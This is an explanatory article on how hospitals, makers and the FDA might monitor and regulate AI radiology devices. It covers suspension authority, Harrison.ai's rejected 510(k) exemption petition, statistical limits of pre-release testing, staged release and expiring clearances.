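Randomly assigning treatment removes the need to guess why doctors chose it. Random assignment would be unethical for a patient with likely sepsis, but might be acceptable for something like an extra follow-up appointment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated randomly assigning follow-up appointments to monitor a program that predicts whether patients will soon return to hospital. This helped them detect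 a loss of accuracy sooner among patients with appointments, but slowed detection among patients without them, because more patients went without an appointment in ordinary care and that group therefore supplied more data. A monitoring chart that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect the loss and sometimes among the slowest.

To learn whether the warnings help patients, researchers can randomly choose which hospital wards use the program, or introduce it to wards in random order (a stepped-wedge trial). *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds only a few such trials. Most studies compare outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a program, so they can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes in care.

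Monitoring can also overestimate the sensitivity of programs that detect existing disease. If only patients with an alert get a biopsy, doctors will confirm the cancers that the program found but few of those it missed. Statisticians call this verification bias. The hospital can correct for it by giving a definitive test to a random sample of patients without an alert, if the test is safe enough.

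### Who may switch the system off

An alarm is of little use if nobody has authority to act on it. Marcus Schabacker runs ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices. In November 2026 he urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they install an AI product. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates the decisions to override a single result, suspend the system across a unit, and put it back into use.

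Any radiologist should be able to override an alert from the bleeding detector. A named senior radiologist could have the power to suspend the program at any hour without the maker's agreement. A single alert attached to the wrong patient is enough reason to suspend it. If a CUSUM chart reaches its limit, the hospital could spend a few days checking the scans before suspending the program, because the alarm may be false. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when it lacks the inputs it needs or its performance goes outside preset limits.

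Suspending an AI system disrupts some services more than others. Without the bleeding detector, radiologists may reach urgent scans later. A breast-screening programme that has replaced one of its two radiologists with AI would need to find more readers immediately. Managers may hesitate to suspend a system if they have no staff to take over its work, so the hospital needs a backup plan from the start.

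Before the hospital restarts the program, someone other than the person who fixed it should test the corrected version on the cases that failed and on a sample of ordinary ones. The hospital can restore the previous version instead, but only if the maker still supports it.

### Who does the work and who pays

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and software stability while hospitals monitor safety in their own clinics. This division is sensible, but neither side has much reason to pay for the expensive part, which is checking whether the AI's results were correct. A specialist who spent five minutes re-reading each of 6,900 scans would need 575 hours.

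Hospitals want manufacturers to do more of the monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that companies must be responsible for the products they sell, that hospitals often can't see how these products work, and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. The FDA's adverse event form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and the association wants it to also cover unstable algorithms and differences between training data and actual patients.

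Two device-industry trade groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, oppose new rules written specifically for AI. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, they told the FDA that existing quality-system rules already require companies to handle complaints and monitor feedback. However, complaints seldom reveal that a device missed a bleed.

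Hospitals may also have a reason not to monitor their AI systems. Owens and colleagues argue that institutions are not always liable for harm they say they didn't know about, so careful monitoring may expose a hospital to claims it would otherwise avoid. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring every hospital that uses a high-risk system to report the same few figures.

Professional societies could pool monitoring results from hospitals. The American College of Cardiology already runs a registry that the FDA has used to study heart devices. Hospitals could take part without sending patient records to a central database. In the British trial of the monitoring platform, each trust analysed its own images and shared only summary results.

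The FDA has asked for advice on monitoring AI devices after release but has not decided who should be responsible for what. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked how companies and hospitals measure performance in actual use, what data they rely on, and what triggers a closer look. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The agency acknowledged that tests on stored data are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments", but said it was not proposing a change in policy. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. The agency aims to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

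On 18 November 2026 Schabacker announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in actual use. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part. Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals.

ECRI has also opened its existing problem-reporting network to reports about AI. In an ECRI survey, 9% of respondents said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The network can collect such cases but doesn't track how often people use the products. The FDA project could supply that count if the participating hospitals record every use in the same way. It could also give hospitals that see only a few bleeds a month enough cases to detect a decline in performance.

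## What evidence should be required before release

If hospitals and makers could spot a failing AI product quickly, regulators could reasonably ask for less evidence before sale. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading scans, asked the FDA to take this approach. Under its proposal, a company with one 510(k) clearance for radiology AI could sell further products without a new clearance if it monitored them, gave users more information and made sure they had training. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026.

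### What Harrison.ai proposed

The petition covered four types of software: programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, those that assess a possible cancer, those that do both, and triage programs. These account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

Under the petition, a clearance for triage software would have exempted only further triage software. Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a clearance for any of the other three types would have exempted all three of those types. A company whose program finds broken wrists on X-rays could therefore have started selling one that assesses breast lesions without prior review.

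Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out. Its chest X-ray program can identify 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States, according to *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion piece by two doctors with ties to the company through board service and joint research. They also cite a review that found 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States.

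Those figures show that the two markets differ, but not which regulator made the mistake. The resurfacing version of the ASR hip was also sold only abroad, and American patients were better off without it.

The law allows the FDA to exempt a Class II device from the 510(k) requirement if a 510(k) isn't necessary to assure the device's safety and effectiveness. If the agency doesn't answer an exemption petition within 180 days, the exemption takes effect automatically. The FDA's Federal Register notice (2025) lists four factors the agency generally considers. One is whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone, or whether such a change wouldn't materially increase the risk.

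### Support and opposition

The FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition, most of them opposed. Two other makers of radiology AI, Lunit and Quibim, supported it. Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) process for each minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety for an experienced company, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Quibim said the process pushes companies to seek clearance for one finding at a time, although a radiologist looks for many at once.

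A third maker, RevealDx, wanted the FDA to reject the whole petition because nobody had shown that monitoring after sale works for these products. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, said existing review filters out poor algorithms. That overstates how well review works, because the neck-fracture software that missed nearly half the fractures in Wisconsin came from a product line the FDA had cleared.

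The Radiological Society of North America, in its comment (RSNA, 2026), objected to treating one product's good performance as evidence that the same company's next product will work. How well a program reads mammograms is weak evidence of how well its maker's lung program will perform, because the patients, the physics of the images and the typical errors all differ.

The American College of Radiology (2026) took a middle position and listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the exemption. It said a company's earlier clearance should be for the same type of device and kind of scan, and in a clinically related area. Otherwise, a company might seek an easy clearance just to qualify for an exemption on a product that is harder to clear. The college also noted that exempt products would have no public 510(k) summary, which is often the only place a hospital can find out how a maker tested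 its software.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA's main objection was that a clearance applies to a product and does not certify the company. A company may hold a clearance without being proficient in the methods behind that product, let alone those a different product needs. As evidence, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency cited its record with one type of detection or diagnosis software. It had put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software.

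*Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's reply to the refusal, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every submission falls short, the FDA should re-examine its demands. The figure weakens the company's case, because experience plainly did not produce adequate submissions. But it can't show that the holds protected patients. To show that, the FDA would have to publish how often a hold led a company to correct an inflated accuracy figure, change the software or drop a finding. Harrison.ai itself wants the agency to track how often companies narrow their products during review.

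The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a harmful change. When a program marks a mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy. Harrison.ai had pointed out that such software has few adverse event reports. The FDA answered that errors such as false positives don't get recorded as adverse events, and that its own review may have kept the number low (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*).

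Under the petition, each company would have judged what monitoring its product needed, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate the plan. The agency called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health". It suggested predetermined change control plans instead. Harrison.ai replied that such plans don't reduce the evidence a program with many findings initially needs.

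Makers can still get broad products cleared through the ordinary 510(k) route. In September, the journalist Jeff Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the FDA had cleared a program that finds several kinds of chest abnormality. Its maker derived the program from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. One clearance doesn't show that the route is quick or cheap, but it weakens the claim that 510(k) can't accommodate such software.

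### How much a clean test can rule out

Both sides have to contend with a limit on any test before sale. Suppose a serious failure, such as an alert attached to the wrong patient, occurs in a share *p* of cases. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

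Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below assumes a hospital that takes 50 relevant scans a day.

| Cases tested without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Time to collect them at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 16 years |

The typical AI device with a published test size was tested on about 300 participants. Harrison.ai says its products have affected 6.7 million patients. Among that many people, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean 67,000 failures, and even 1 in 10,000 would mean 670.

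A single failure during the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. Only relevant cases count. To rule out that a detector misses more than one large bleed in 100, a tester needs 300 scans that show a large bleed, and the detector must flag all of them. If one scan in 200 shows a large bleed, the tester would have to search about 60,000 scans to find that many. Stored scans help because testers can pick out the positive ones.

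Testing at more hospitals helps reveal faults that depend on the hospital, such as a scanner the program handles badly, but testing more scans from the same hospital does not. If a program works well at three hospitals chosen at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). With six hospitals the limit is 39%, with ten it is 26%, and with 30 it is about 10%. Aidoc tested its neck-fracture program on scans from three sites in 2019 and from six in 2024. Makers seldom choose sites at random, so the true uncertainty is greater.

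### When a delay is worth it

No practical study can rule out rare failures, so some will always show up after release. Whether to require a longer study depends on how much harm the delay would cause and how quickly monitoring would detect a bad product.

Let *q* be the chance that a new program does more harm than good, and suppose a bad program harms as many patients each month as a good one helps. A study that reliably identifies bad programs delays release by *T* months. Without it, a bad program stays in use for *M* months before anyone withdraws it. The study prevents more harm than it causes if:

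*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *T*

Suppose one program in five is bad and a study before release would take six months. Patients benefit from the study if a bad program would otherwise stay in use for more than 24 months, for example because nobody notices the problem for three years. If monitoring would catch the problem in six months, patients would do better without the study.

Harrison.ai's case depends heavily on monitoring, which has a poor record. The first large study to show that mammography software was raising false alarms appeared nine years after the FDA approved the software. The agency itself has described its methods of monitoring the market as inadequate, according to a STAT article excerpted in PAIR Center's *A provocative proposal asks the FDA to let some AI devices* (2026). Reports from doctors won't fill the gap because, as the American College of Radiology explains, a radiologist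 who disagrees with a program about one finding normally writes the correct report and moves on to the next patient.

The FDA has not ruled out such a trade for generative AI. Accepting the trade could be reasonable if monitoring improved enough to shorten *M* to a few months.

### What each kind of study can reveal

A larger study of the wrong kind won't find the fault that matters. The six main kinds differ in which failures they expose:

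| Study | What happens | Failures it can reveal | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | Engineers run the software on prepared inputs, including damaged files | Crashes, mixed-up patients, wrong measurements | Errors on patients unlike the prepared cases |
| Retrospective test at new sites | The software reads stored scans from hospitals that supplied no training data | Lower accuracy with other scanners or patients | Faults in the hospital's connections; doctors' reactions |
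| Reader study | Radiologists read the same stored scans with and without the software | Marks that doctors ignore or trust too much | Behaviour with real patients, where disease is rare |
| Silent trial | The software runs on live scans, but nobody acts on its output | Scans that never reach it, late results, false alarms at true prevalence | Any effect on doctors or patients |
| Prospective study | Doctors use the software and researchers follow the results | Extra tests, added work, careless reading | What would have happened without it, if there is no comparison group |
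| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinics get the software | Whether care is better or worse than without it | Rare harms; problems in other settings or later versions |

Retrospective tests are the cheapest way to measure accuracy on patients, since the scans and usually the diagnoses already exist. They are also the most practical way to find weak spots. Slides published by the National Academies report that brain-bleed software in real use found 82.2% of bleeds overall and 86.2% of acute ones, but only 45.5% of subacute bleeds, which are typically days to weeks old. A maker could easily miss this weakness by testing too few subacute bleeds. If a test set contained ten and the software flagged five, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 19% to 81%.

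Reader studies are the most disputed form of evidence. The FDA commonly recommends them for software that detects or diagnoses, but does not strictly require them. Harrison.ai says they are costly and often unlike real practice. It favours standalone tests, which compare the software's output directly with the correct diagnosis, arguing that doctors check the output anyway.

The time reader studies take is a serious problem for software with many findings. If 20 radiologists each read 200 scans twice, once with the software and once without, a study of one finding takes 8,000 readings. Separate studies of 124 findings would take 992,000 readings, or more than 16,000 hours at a minute each. Makers can reduce the number of readings by studying several findings on the same scans. The FDA could also require reader studies only for the most dangerous findings and accept standalone tests for the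 rest.

But the fact that doctors check the output is a poor reason to drop reader studies altogether. Radiologists also checked the old mammography software's marks, and in practice the software brought little or no benefit. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, a think tank that opposed the petition, cites that history as a reason to demand evidence of benefit to patients. If reader studies are too artificial, the remedy is a study closer to practice, since a standalone test doesn't measure doctors' reactions at all. Standalone tests are easier to defend for triage software, because radiologists still read every scan.

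A reader study doesn't have to take long either. Innolitics' *How to Plan MRMC and Standalone Studies for a 3-Month 510(k)*, a consultancy's guide, sets out a schedule in which the maker files on day 90 and gets clearance on day 180. The maker starts the reader study first, while still collecting cases for the standalone test. This is a best case from a company that sells such help. A trial that has to wait for patients' outcomes can take much longer. The Swedish breast-screening trial took nearly five years to produce its main results.

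A silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, falls between these extremes. Ten hospitals that each do 50 head scans a day, with bleeding on 1% of them, would see 100 bleeds in 20 days. The trial would also expose installation faults like the one at Lahey Hospital. The maker of an emergency program that has already passed a retrospective test seems to have little reason to skip a silent trial.

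### Matching evidence to risk

Few people dispute that riskier products need stronger evidence. The FDA already does not expect a submission for some software that logs a person's weight or reminds them to take medicine, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The device makers' group AdvaMed (2026) argues that reviewing low-risk laboratory tests wastes time the agency's reviewers need for newer products such as AI. This is a fair point, since the FDA has fewer AI specialists than it did in early 2025.

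Disagreement starts over how to measure risk. The FDA's paper on generative AI considers the software's independence and the harm an error could do. Regulators should also ask whether anyone would notice the error in time. A doctor can see and correct a heart outline that a program draws in the wrong place, but when a program fails to flag a small bleed, there is no visible mistake to correct.

A bleeding detector that only reorders the queue might need a retrospective test at new sites followed by a silent trial. Software that marks cancers would also need evidence of how radiologists respond to the marks. Software that replaces one of two radiologists, as in the Swedish trial, removes a person who would have caught some of its errors, so it should normally be tested in a randomised trial before release.

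The strongest objection to requiring trials before release is that the riskiest products may also offer the largest benefits. Rural patients with no radiologist on duty at night might gain most from software that works alone, but they would have to wait through years of trials. The best response is to let a few hospitals use such products under close supervision while the trial runs, so that some patients benefit early, and to delay wider release until the results are in.

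Regulators also have to decide how well a product must perform. For generative AI, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The choice could decide whether a product passes, because a panel's agreed reading will usually be more accurate than a typical doctor's. However, a patient treated during a night shift may not have access to either.

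Some software will be hard to evaluate under any of these schemes. In late November 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to a Harrison.ai program that drafts whole radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation brings closer contact with the agency during development and priority in review. Any sentence in a drafted report can be wrong, and the FDA acknowledges that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

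### Clearances that expire

A 510(k) clearance does not expire. Tinglong Dai proposes ending it after five years for devices that still lack public evidence. Supporters of lighter review before sale could make a similar argument. The two doctors writing for RealClearHealth point out that hospitals and licensing boards reassess doctors throughout their careers, and say AI needs comparable treatment.

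At present, a maker that never collects the data can keep selling its product unless a regulator proves something is wrong. If clearance had an expiry date, the maker would have to produce the data to keep selling.

Past experience suggests this threat matters. In January 2012 the FDA ordered follow-up studies from companies that sold surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. The mesh had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and reports of serious complications had accumulated. Most of the companies stopped selling it instead of doing the studies. In April 2019 the FDA told the last two to stop because they had not shown that the mesh was reasonably safe and effective. Some women still received it during the seven years after the orders.

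Companies may also find faults when they carry out follow-up studies, which is one possible reason the high-risk devices with required studies had more serious recalls in Mooghali's data.

Expiry would also burden hospitals and patients who depend on a good product with a small market. Europe has had a backlog in recertifying existing devices, and the same could happen in the United States. The FDA could avoid much of this by starting with new clearances, staggering the dates and granting extensions to makers whose studies are on schedule. It would probably need new powers from Congress.

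The reporting deadline should depend on how long it takes to learn whether the software was right, and five years is longer than some products need. Ten hospitals that each see a bleed every two days would supply 1,000 confirmed bleeds in 200 days, so the maker of a bleeding detector could report within a year or two. Breast-screening software needs longer, because cancers missed at one screening may take two years to appear.

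### Staged release

In a staged release, the maker supplies a few hospitals first and expands only if the results hold up. Two of the studies that the FDA mentions in its generative AI paper recommend something like a doctor's period of supervised practice.

Suppose a fault attaches an alert to the wrong patient once in every 5,000 scans, and the maker needs two weeks after the first incident to find and fix the cause. If 1,000 hospitals start using the program on the same day and each runs 50 scans a day, the fault affects ten patients a day, or about 140 before it is fixed. If only ten hospitals use the program at first, the fault affects two or three patients before it is fixed.

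Releasing the program to ten hospitals first would delay it for the other 990. Those ten would take 60 days to reach the 30,000 scans needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. That is a modest wait for most software, and patients elsewhere may be no worse off if the program's benefit is still uncertain. Two months is too short to detect harms that develop slowly, so staged release can't replace longer monitoring.

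A better objection is that the first hospitals will be unusual. Large academic centres tend to volunteer, and they have specialists who notice errors. The first stage should therefore include small hospitals and older scanners, and the extra work will need funding. Even then, a program that succeeds at ten hospitals could still fail at up to a quarter of the rest, which is a reason to add a second stage with 50 or 100 hospitals before general release.

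Proposals from the American College of Radiology would make this workable. The college wanted the FDA to let makers sell exempt products only to sites that commit to a national registry, which would compare each site's results with other sites' results. The college runs such a registry and so has a stake in the idea, but the FDA could accept any registry that met its standards. Regulators would then see the same data as the maker before agreeing to a wider release.

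### Disclosing recalled predicates

Companies can now choose whether to disclose a predicate's design-related recall. Requiring disclosure would take companies very little work, since the recalls are already public and each company knows which predicate it cited. It would also help reviewers identify a group of devices with an unusually high risk of recall.

Companies might object that disclosing a predicate's recall would stigmatise a new product that corrects the fault. The rule could require them to state the cause of the recall and how they dealt with it, which would help companies that had corrected the fault and expose those that had been careless. Companies could still avoid disclosure by citing another predicate, unless the rule also covered their own earlier versions.

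Disclosure would still identify few future recalls in advance, and even fewer among AI products whose predicates contain no AI. Hospitals would learn more from accuracy figures broken down by scanner, patient age and type of case. RSNA also asks for a full version history and long-term access to earlier versions, so that a hospital can check whether an update changed the results.

### Acceptance tests at each hospital

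RSNA reports that many radiology practices find AI performs worse than expected on their own patients and have to test it before use. A regulator could require such a test before a hospital uses the software. It is the only kind of evidence that comes from the hospital's own patients and scanners.

Radiologists mainly worry that the duty would move from companies to hospitals without any funding. According to the American College of Radiology, American practices get no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and most small ones would have to rely on the maker's claims. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 40 hours of a radiologist's time on one program, the total would be 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

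A basic test would cost much less. Each hospital could confirm that scans reach the software, that results return to the right patient, and that the software flags most of about 30 past positive cases. This would catch a broken connection or a collapse in detection like the one in Wisconsin.

Makers should pay for much of this testing, because they gain from the sale and can spread the cost across customers. A hospital can write that into the purchase contract, along with the right to return software that fails. But the hospital, or someone independent of the maker, should choose the scans and score the results. A maker that chose the scans could leave out the most difficult ones.
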